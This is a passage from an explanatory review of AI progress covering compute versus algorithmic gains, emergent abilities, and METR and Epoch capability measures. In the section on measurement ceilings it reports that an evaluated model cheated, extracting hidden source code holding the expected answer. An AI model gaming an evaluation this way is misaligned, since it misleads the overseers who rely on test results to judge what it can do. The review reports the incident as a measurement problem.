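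Some changes are hard to test in such a small model, so the team took estimates from other studies. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, about 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. With these included, the changes they could identify accounted for about 76-fold progress, about 290 times less than the 22,000-fold progress that Ho and colleagues had inferred.

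### The Transformer at larger scales

Gundlach and colleagues think the gap exists because some ideas become more valuable as compute grows. Earlier work in computer vision had hinted at this. Erdil and Besiroglu noted that a miniature vision Transformer performed poorly when Andrej Karpathy tried it with no more compute than a 1989 image-recognition network, so an idea that is very valuable today might have been useless on the computers of that time.

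To test this with text, the team trained LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The remaining loss fell as compute increased, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. At a total loss of 5.3, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at 4.4 it was 29 times as efficient.

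Most other ideas made little difference to the slope. When the team reversed the four refinements made since 2017, the Transformer's exponent fell only to 0.089. The newer rule for adjusting parameters also gave a roughly constant gain. These results fit Ord's view that ideas usually lower only the constant, with the Transformer as the exception.

The other scale-dependent change was the switch from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's. The team calculated, without running new experiments, how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice if the Chinchilla formula were true. The two recommendations are similar in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge as compute grows, so developers with more compute gain more from the switch.

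Extending these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured in logarithms because gains of this kind multiply. Much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have come from using two ideas at ever larger scales. Earlier analysts could easily have missed this because compute grew about fourfold a year, so an effect of compute would have looked like an effect of time.

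For tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the team estimates that a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the gain from a decade of Moore's Law.

These numbers depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP and the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five powers of ten. The total gain of 3,360 would fall to 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. In an earlier version of the study, described in Epoch AI's review, the total was over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. The larger compute budget explains only part of that difference.

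The experiments could be biased in either direction. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the efficiency gap. But every passage was only 128 tokens long, which probably helped the LSTMs, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind on the later parts of a passage. Another study found that Transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs in speech recognition, but several others found that architecture barely changes the scaling exponent.

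The factor of 3.7 for Chinchilla's advice also needs correction because the team used the original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later recovered, the same calculation gives about 2.2. This would not change the 88%, because the team extrapolated the combined gain and then used the formula to divide it between the two changes. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's advice.

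The evidence that the Transformer's advantage is growing is therefore much better than the evidence for its present size. Estimates at an intermediate scale help a little. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60-fold, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Why an idea can gain value with compute

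A little algebra shows how different exponents produce a growing gain. Suppose the avoidable loss is aC^-α for the old method and bC^-β for the new one, where C is compute. If the new method can match the old one with G times less compute, then

b(C/G)^-β = aC^-α

and solving for the gain gives

G = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the idea is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. Liu and Gore expect this for improvements within the current class of models. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. With α = 0.04 and β = 0.05, it grows as C^0.2, so 100,000 times more compute makes the gain ten times larger.

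Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents that are further apart, 0.067 and 0.093. With these exponents, the gain grows as C^0.28, so 100,000 times more compute makes the gain 25 times larger.

In this formula, C is the amount of compute that the old method uses. If C is instead the new method's compute, and the gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it, the gain grows faster, as C^(β/α − 1). In the simple example, it then becomes about 18 times larger instead of ten. On the curves fitted to real networks, a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using a few hundred times less compute, but an LSTM would need a few thousand times more compute to match a Transformer trained with that amount. Both figures come from the same two curves, so the compute gain from the Transformer depends on which model's budget is fixed.

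### Why there is no unique split

When the gain from an idea depends on compute, there is more than one way to divide the credit for progress. Suppose the two methods from the simple example both have an avoidable loss of 1.00 at some small budget.

| | Small budget | 100,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| New method | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Whichever change comes first, the field starts with the old method and a small compute budget and ends with the new method and a large one. If developers add the compute first, the loss falls from 1.00 to 0.63, and the new method then lowers it to 0.56, so the new method gets about 16% of the credit. If they adopt the new method first, the loss stays at 1.00 until they add the compute, and compute gets all the credit.

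Averaging the two orders, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, gives the idea 8%. This is a reasonable convention, but the reduction from 0.63 to 0.56 required both the idea and the compute, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

Progress is easier to divide between ideas and compute when an idea gives the same gain at every scale. An idea that always doubles effective compute adds one doubling whether developers adopt it before or after they buy more chips. Progress measured in doublings of effective compute can therefore be split between the two, though their shares of a gain in benchmark score may still depend on which came first.

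We can still answer narrower questions, such as how well LSTMs would perform with modern compute budgets, or how well modern methods would perform with those of 2012. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that both would fall far short of current models. The Transformer alone would have brought only a modest gain at the smallest compute budgets, and more compute alone would have improved the older networks much less than it improved newer ones.

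This weakens the contribution thesis as a claim about language-model pre-training up to 2023. Ho and colleagues already attributed less of the growth in effective compute to ideas than to hardware budgets, and the share they credited to ideas included gains that existed only because compute had grown. But this does not show that scale deserves all the credit, because those gains also required the invention of the Transformer.

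### Whether better data explains more

Data may also explain the gap between the small gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations and the large ones in the historical record. They ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total of 3,360, but Beren Millidge and others argue that most progress within the current approach came from data.

Training data has changed a great deal. GPT-2's successors in public research started from about 9 billion tokens from pages shared on Reddit. Recent collections draw on the whole web, and some of their developers train a separate model to predict which pages will help, as Patel and Han describe in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. Companies also buy specially written material, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Epoch AI's review. This spending shows that companies think data matters, but it doesn't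 show how much the data improved their models.

A smaller model can also learn from the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. An analyst who counts only the smaller model's compute will record a more than thirtyfold reduction in training compute. But DistilBERT depended on BERT, so part of this "algorithmic progress" is the compute used to train BERT. Distillation explains imitations that take little compute to train better than it explains progress at the frontier.

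Jack Morris extends the argument to the whole history of deep learning in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He argues that each of four breakthroughs gave researchers access to a new source of data. AlexNet used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and the Transformer used text from the web. Training on human feedback added people's judgments of which answers are good, and reasoning models learn from calculators, compilers and other programs that can check their work. Morris thinks most of the underlying methods existed by the 1990s and that other architectures might have worked in place of the Transformer.

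Morris's main evidence is a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of network, until it matched a Transformer trained on the same data. This shows that the Transformer is not the only design that works, but not that LSTMs would have been good enough. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, LSTMs would have needed hundreds or thousands of times more compute than Transformers at modern scales, and a source of data is of little use if learning from it takes too much compute. Morris's account also depends on new methods, because in each of his four cases somebody had to find a way to use the data.

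Data cannot explain all the progress in vision either. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold reduction in training compute across models trained on the same set of images, so the reduction must have come from better methods.

For recent language models, Millidge's case is stronger, because Patel and Han found a larger gain from better data than from better model designs. The modest gain from designs agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that refinements to the Transformer have been minor. It does not contradict their claim about the Transformer itself, because Patel and Han could not have measured the switch from LSTMs. Their series of models begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. Architecture could therefore have contributed a lot before 2019 even if data contributed a lot afterward.

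The size of the later contribution is still uncertain. The developers of DCLM, a public dataset, claim a tenfold gain in efficiency, but in the same study most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Those comparisons used 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, far more than Gundlach and colleagues used. Better data could also become more valuable with scale. In some experiments, choosing training examples well made the error fall faster than a power law.

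Data also helps explain improvements that scale-dependent ideas cannot. Ho notes that capabilities rose in the year before his review even though training compute grew little. Ideas that gain value only as compute grows should have gained little in that period. He thinks better data is the likelier cause, but he isn't convinced that either effect is large enough to account for tenfold progress a year.

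### Differences between companies

If methods matter, companies that know more should get better results from the same compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens and colleagues looked for such advantages. The "secret sauce" includes private training techniques, high-quality datasets, larger models to learn from and good engineering.

One study attributes 14% to 18% of the differences in performance between language models to the company that built them. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. Private techniques and shared progress both greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability below the frontier.

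The factor of 61 is the extreme case rather than a typical company's advantage, but it is large enough to cast doubt on older estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates usually assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If efficient developers release more models in later years, an analyst who assumes this will mistake differences between companies for progress over time.

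Differences in training data may help explain the apparent conflict between this result and that of Gundlach and colleagues, who found less than 100-fold progress at small scales over more than a decade. A developer today can train a small model on data that a much larger one produced or selected, and Mertens and colleagues count this as part of the developer's advantage. The small networks in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were not trained on such data. Some of the secret sauce may therefore come from earlier spending on compute, which again makes it hard to separate ideas from scale.

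### Whether growing compute shaped the ideas

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress may slow if compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues examine this conclusion in an appendix. They accept that the usual formula for capability, A × T, is wrong, and offer an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T. Under this formula, a better method helps only as long as there is enough compute to take advantage of it.

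Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 does nothing, because compute has become the limit. If T then also rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000. Someone who saw only the last step would give compute all the credit, although the gain also depended on the earlier improvement in the method.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason for the pattern in Gundlach and colleagues' data. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that nobody could afford to use, and no way to test them. Economists call this directed technical change: people invent what their circumstances make worthwhile. If compute had stayed scarce, researchers might have put the same effort into getting more from small training runs,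 as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

No experiment has tested this directly, but progress on a fixed target makes it plausible. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Even Byrnes's lower estimate of about a hundredfold means efficiency nearly doubled every year at a scale that larger models had long surpassed. But GPT-2 was about 50 times larger than the biggest Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so these estimates provide little evidence about progress on tiny models.

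Cunningham and colleagues go too far when they say that the scaling experiments show "conclusively" that progress has favored large budgets, because Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate so far. But Cunningham and colleagues' explanation still matters for any estimate of how AI would have progressed with less compute. An analyst can estimate how the Transformer would have performed on 2012 budgets, but not what researchers would have invented if they had expected to keep those budgets.

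## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Most estimates of how much ideas and compute each contributed to AI progress rely on loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. A particular ability might still appear abruptly. If so, a developer could produce a sudden gain by buying more compute, without any new idea, and sudden gains would be poor evidence that progress comes from insight.

### Abilities that small models seem to lack

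Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near random guessing as compute grows, then rise well above it. They collected dozens of examples from published results. On a test of short sums and multiplications, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several powers of ten, then did much better at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. LaMDA, a family of Google models, improved similarly at about 10²³ FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better.

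Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when its prompt contained a single example. Its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, later scored above chance without that change, so more compute turned out to be enough.

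Charts of this kind can make a change look more sudden than it is, because they contain few models. When other researchers examined GPT-3's arithmetic in 2023, OpenAI offered access to four sizes of the model, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest. A steady improvement between those two sizes would look like a jump.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

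| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 67% |

On a task with 20 independent steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 98% raises the chance of completing the whole task from about 1% to about 67%. The earlier improvement from 60% to 80% was slightly larger, but it left the completion rate near zero. A researcher who looked only at completed tasks would conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly, although the model had been improving all along.

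Small tests make this worse. On a test with 100 such tasks, a model with a 1.2% chance of completing each one still has a 31% chance of scoring zero. A model with 60% accuracy per step would need about 27,000 attempts on average to succeed once.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. They rescored the same answers by counting how many symbols would have to change to make each one correct, and the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

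In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had marked as emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules overall. The arithmetic results are better evidence because scoring the same answers differently made the jump disappear.

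Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the right answer improved in small models even while the score stayed close to chance. They did not think this settled the matter, because a forecaster can't tell from the improving loss when the score will start to rise.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues explain jumps on multiple-choice tests differently, because the model gives only one answer and the jump can't come from multiplying the probabilities of many steps. As models grow, the probability they give the right option can start rising long before it overtakes the other options, but the score changes only when it does.

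Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models' abilities with their pre-training loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens of training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight of the datasets, but stayed at chance on the other four until the loss fell to about 2.2.

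For two of these four datasets, MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, the team also used scores that change continuously. The probability the models gave to the right option stayed flat above the threshold too. The Brier score, an error measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues showed why this can mislead. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so a model that gives each of four options 25% gets 0.75 without knowing anything. Above the threshold, the models did no better than that, so the early improvement could have come from less confidence in wrong answers.

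This is good evidence that some thresholds are more than an effect of scoring, but it doesn't show a sudden leap, because scores rose gradually past the threshold. The four datasets also cover only two kinds of test, exam questions and math word problems, each in two languages. The value of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

Other evidence comes from abrupt changes in small networks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including the length and variety of its words, jumped at the same time, which would not happen if the jump came from a single badly chosen metric.

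Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail it completely. The outcome depends on their random starting parameters, and larger models succeed more often. The paper's own experiments used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task.

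This would let both sides of the dispute be partly right. Suppose 30% of training runs at one model size learn a skill, and 70% at the next size up do. The average over many runs rises smoothly, even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. Developers usually train a very large model only once, so they see only one outcome. A jump in ability between two published models may therefore be partly due to luck.

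A practical reply to the argument about scoring is that a user may care only about full success. Someone who needs a working program gets little from one that is 95% right, and for that person the rise from 1% to 67% in the example is real. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work by Schaeffer and colleagues had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. But the argument about scoring concerns whether the rise could have been predicted, which doesn't depend on how useful the ability is. In the 20-step example, someone who measured the accuracy of each step could have predicted the rise.

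### A smooth curve made of small jumps

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how the loss could fall smoothly even if individual skills appear abruptly. It supposes that predicting text takes many separate facts and skills, called quanta, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.

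Let *k* be a quantum's place on the list. The model assumes that the share of tokens that depend on it follows a power law:

p_k = k^-(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly the shares shrink, and ζ(α+1) makes them add up to 1. Each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that depend on it. After a network has learned the first *n* quanta, its avoidable loss is the total reduction that the remaining quanta would bring, which is roughly proportional to n^-α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the network's parameter count N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^-α, which is the usual scaling law.

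For language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. With that value, the formula implies that the thousandth quantum matters for only about one token in 22,000. A network could learn that skill suddenly, and someone who needed it would notice, but the average loss would barely change.

They first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to find the three relevant digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones and work out whether their sum was odd. Some subtasks appeared in the training data much more often than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss across all of them followed a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data has the right structure, but the team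 had built that structure into the data.

The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined how well the Pythia models predicted about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They think this is because most tokens depend on many quanta. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because any smooth curve could be the sum of enough small jumps.

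"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also describes a direct search for the quanta. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall as a power law with a slope of about -1.08. The measured slope was -1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is compatible with the theory, but also with any scaling exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44.

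Later work supports some parts of the model and questions others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. That would remove the small jumps but keep the curve smooth. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

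The scaling laws described earlier have the same problem. If a network has to see a quantum a fixed number of times before learning it, the data exponent should be α/(α+1), where α is the parameter exponent. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a parameter exponent of 0.35, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095.

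Researchers still find the model useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it as the basis for a scaling law for limited text. But the claim that everything a language model learns comes in discrete pieces remains a conjecture, and Michaud and colleagues say it is probably their riskiest assumption.

### Predicting abilities from smaller models

If abilities come from thresholds, the practical question is whether they can be predicted from the results of small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and compared the models' scores with their loss on general text. The scores improved smoothly along a simple curve on 18 tasks (39%) but not on the other 28.

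The 28 tasks behind the 61% failure rate include some on which models got worse with scale, some on which they got better and then worse, and some with too much noise to show a clear trend. Only one of the five groups, which the researchers call breakthrough scaling, resembles emergence, so the failure rate does not mean that most abilities appear suddenly. The 39% counts how often a curve fitted results that already existed, so it does not measure how often somebody correctly forecast the score of a larger model.

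Some of the irregularity also comes from the experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that the trends differed between the studies for three of them. On a test of common-sense questions, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

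Poor tuning can also hide a trend. Developers choose settings such as the learning rate before training, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are far more sensitive to these choices than large ones. They fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

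Good settings are rarer in small models. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find a good combination about 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. A researcher who tuned both models equally lightly might see the larger one do better for reasons that have little to do with its size. Even with careful tuning, small errors grow when researchers extend the curve, so the team recommends using small models to learn how a design behaves rather than to forecast an exact loss.

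Predicting an ability is harder than predicting loss, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two methods from 2024 that get more information from small models. PassUntil measures very small success rates, so it can distinguish a model with a one-in-27,000 chance of success from one with no chance. The other method gives small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller model size. Researchers can then track how that size changes and estimate what it would be without the extra training.

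The best recent success rates come from a narrower problem, predicting when an ability will appear during a single training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Before a small Transformer can do this, one of its components has to learn to attend to the previous token. In 30 runs with identical settings, the time when that component formed was an almost perfect predictor of the order in which the runs acquired induction. It typically gave 975 steps of warning, about 15% of the training run.

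The researchers then applied their forecasting rule, unchanged, to two kinds of model they had not used before. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs for one and 9 of 10 for the other, with no false alarms. They also designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction. In that language, the simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the model could not acquire induction. A stricter rule that combined the sign with other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

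These forecasts need a known precursor, and researchers have found few. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that methods for explaining the internal workings of neural networks have lagged behind the models' capabilities. Nobody has shown that this forecasting method works for large models or for abilities as complicated as programming, and it does not predict which abilities a larger model will have.

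### Thresholds and ideas

A modest improvement can look like a breakthrough if it lowers a model's loss to the threshold at which an ability appears. Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.20 and a model has a loss of 2.25. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, doubling the compute would close that gap, as would an idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 2. If a developer adopts the idea, the model may suddenly start to pass a test that it would also have passed with twice the compute.

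Ideas can also change the scale at which an ability appears. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, while a version of PaLM with less than half as many parameters and less training compute did better. They suggest that better data and changes to the architecture may explain this. Under the quantization model, data could have this effect by making a skill more common. If a new collection of text makes the thousandth quantum ten times as common, it moves up to about 120th place, and a network with an eighth of the parameters can learn it.

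Step-by-step reasoning is another idea that helps only large models. Asking LaMDA models to reason step by step worked better than asking for a direct answer only once training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP, so the method's sudden success as models grew came from the added compute.

Emergence supports the insight account less than it may seem to. When researchers keep the method fixed and increase only the compute, a jump in ability is evidence of a threshold, and there is no new insight to explain it. Emergence does show that abilities can improve abruptly while loss falls smoothly, so predicting a model's loss may not be enough to predict what it can do. Whether the public sees a jump from one year to the next also depends on how much compute developers add between models.

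These cases also give little support to the leap Byrnes expects, in which a new method quickly becomes better than people at nearly everything. The documented jumps are mostly in particular skills, such as arithmetic or recognizing the sense of a word. Shah and colleagues' assumption of approximate continuity allows for modest surprises of that sort. On MMLU, the broadest of the examples, Du and colleagues found that performance climbed gradually after the threshold.

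## Whether AI capability grows exponentially over time

AI could still improve faster each year even if few of its abilities appear suddenly. The two measures people cite most often on this question seem to disagree. METR's time horizon doubles every few months, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises almost linearly. Both describe largely the same models, and most of the disagreement comes from the scales they use.

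### How the two scales work

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled contractors to attempt most of them and averages the successful times. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates. Each AI model then makes several attempts at every task, and METR fits this curve to the results:

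p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, and t is the time a person needs for it. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^-x) is a standard S-curve, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which p is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are for people, and models usually finish them several times faster. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

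The ECI applies nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below it. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, although most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch changed the scale.

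### The same progress as a line and as a curve

METR's formula has the logarithm of the horizon where Epoch's has capability, which is why one measure can rise in a line while the other rises exponentially. Suppose that a model's horizon is h = 10^(kS), where S is its score on some scale and k is a constant. If S starts at a and rises by b points a year, the horizon after y years is

h = 10^(ka) × 10^(kby)

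This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of 0.301/(kb) years, because 10^0.301 is 2.

METR's data fit this pattern well. Lewis finds that the horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points that a model gains on the whole set of tasks, so k is about 0.05. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a similar rule for the ECI, in which about five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Since 2024, the best ECI score has risen by roughly 14 to 15 points a year. At 15 points, the horizon doubles three times a year, as in this example with invented starting values:

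| Year | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 145 | 80 minutes |
| 2 | 160 | about 11 hours |
| 3 | 175 | about 85 hours |

The index gains 15 points in both the first and third years, while the horizon gains 70 minutes in the first year and about 75 hours in the third. The argument that exponential spending produces linear progress can therefore be right about benchmark scores even if METR is right that task length grows exponentially.

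### Doubling times and the measurement ceiling

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row changes little partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. Both sets of tasks show faster doubling in recent years, but the choice of tasks affects the rate. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

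METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails enough of the tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Measuring longer horizons is expensive, since timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

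Cheating also complicated the measurement. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) raised the ceiling in November by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The exponential trend had therefore continued on tasks with checkable answers, but models did worse where success requires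 judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Horizons are also much shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we put these figures into METR's formula, using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints as the task length, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is not far from METR's rate. But the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16.

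The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. Naam adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and also gets about 16 minutes and slow growth at 80% success. METR's tasks show similar trends at 50% and 80%, so the difference may be specific to this kind of work. Researchers may also give harder problems to better agents, in which case the success rates understate the improvement.

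### Whether capability has a natural unit

Lewis argues that none of these curves can show whether capability itself grows exponentially, because nobody has a scale of capability on which equal steps always mean equal gains. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Test scores don't work this way, because someone who gets six out of ten questions right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

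The ECI does not solve this problem, because the gaps between its scores depend on the choice of σ, the S-curve that Epoch assumes all benchmarks share, apart from differences in difficulty and sharpness. Other curves can fit the scores about as well, and each would space the models differently. Lewis thinks the choice matters little for the broad trend as long as all benchmarks share one curve. If they don't, the data reliably show only the order of the models.

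The time horizon at least has a real unit, but treating it as a measure of capability leads to strange conclusions. After METR corrected an error in March 2026, its horizon estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, going from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined.

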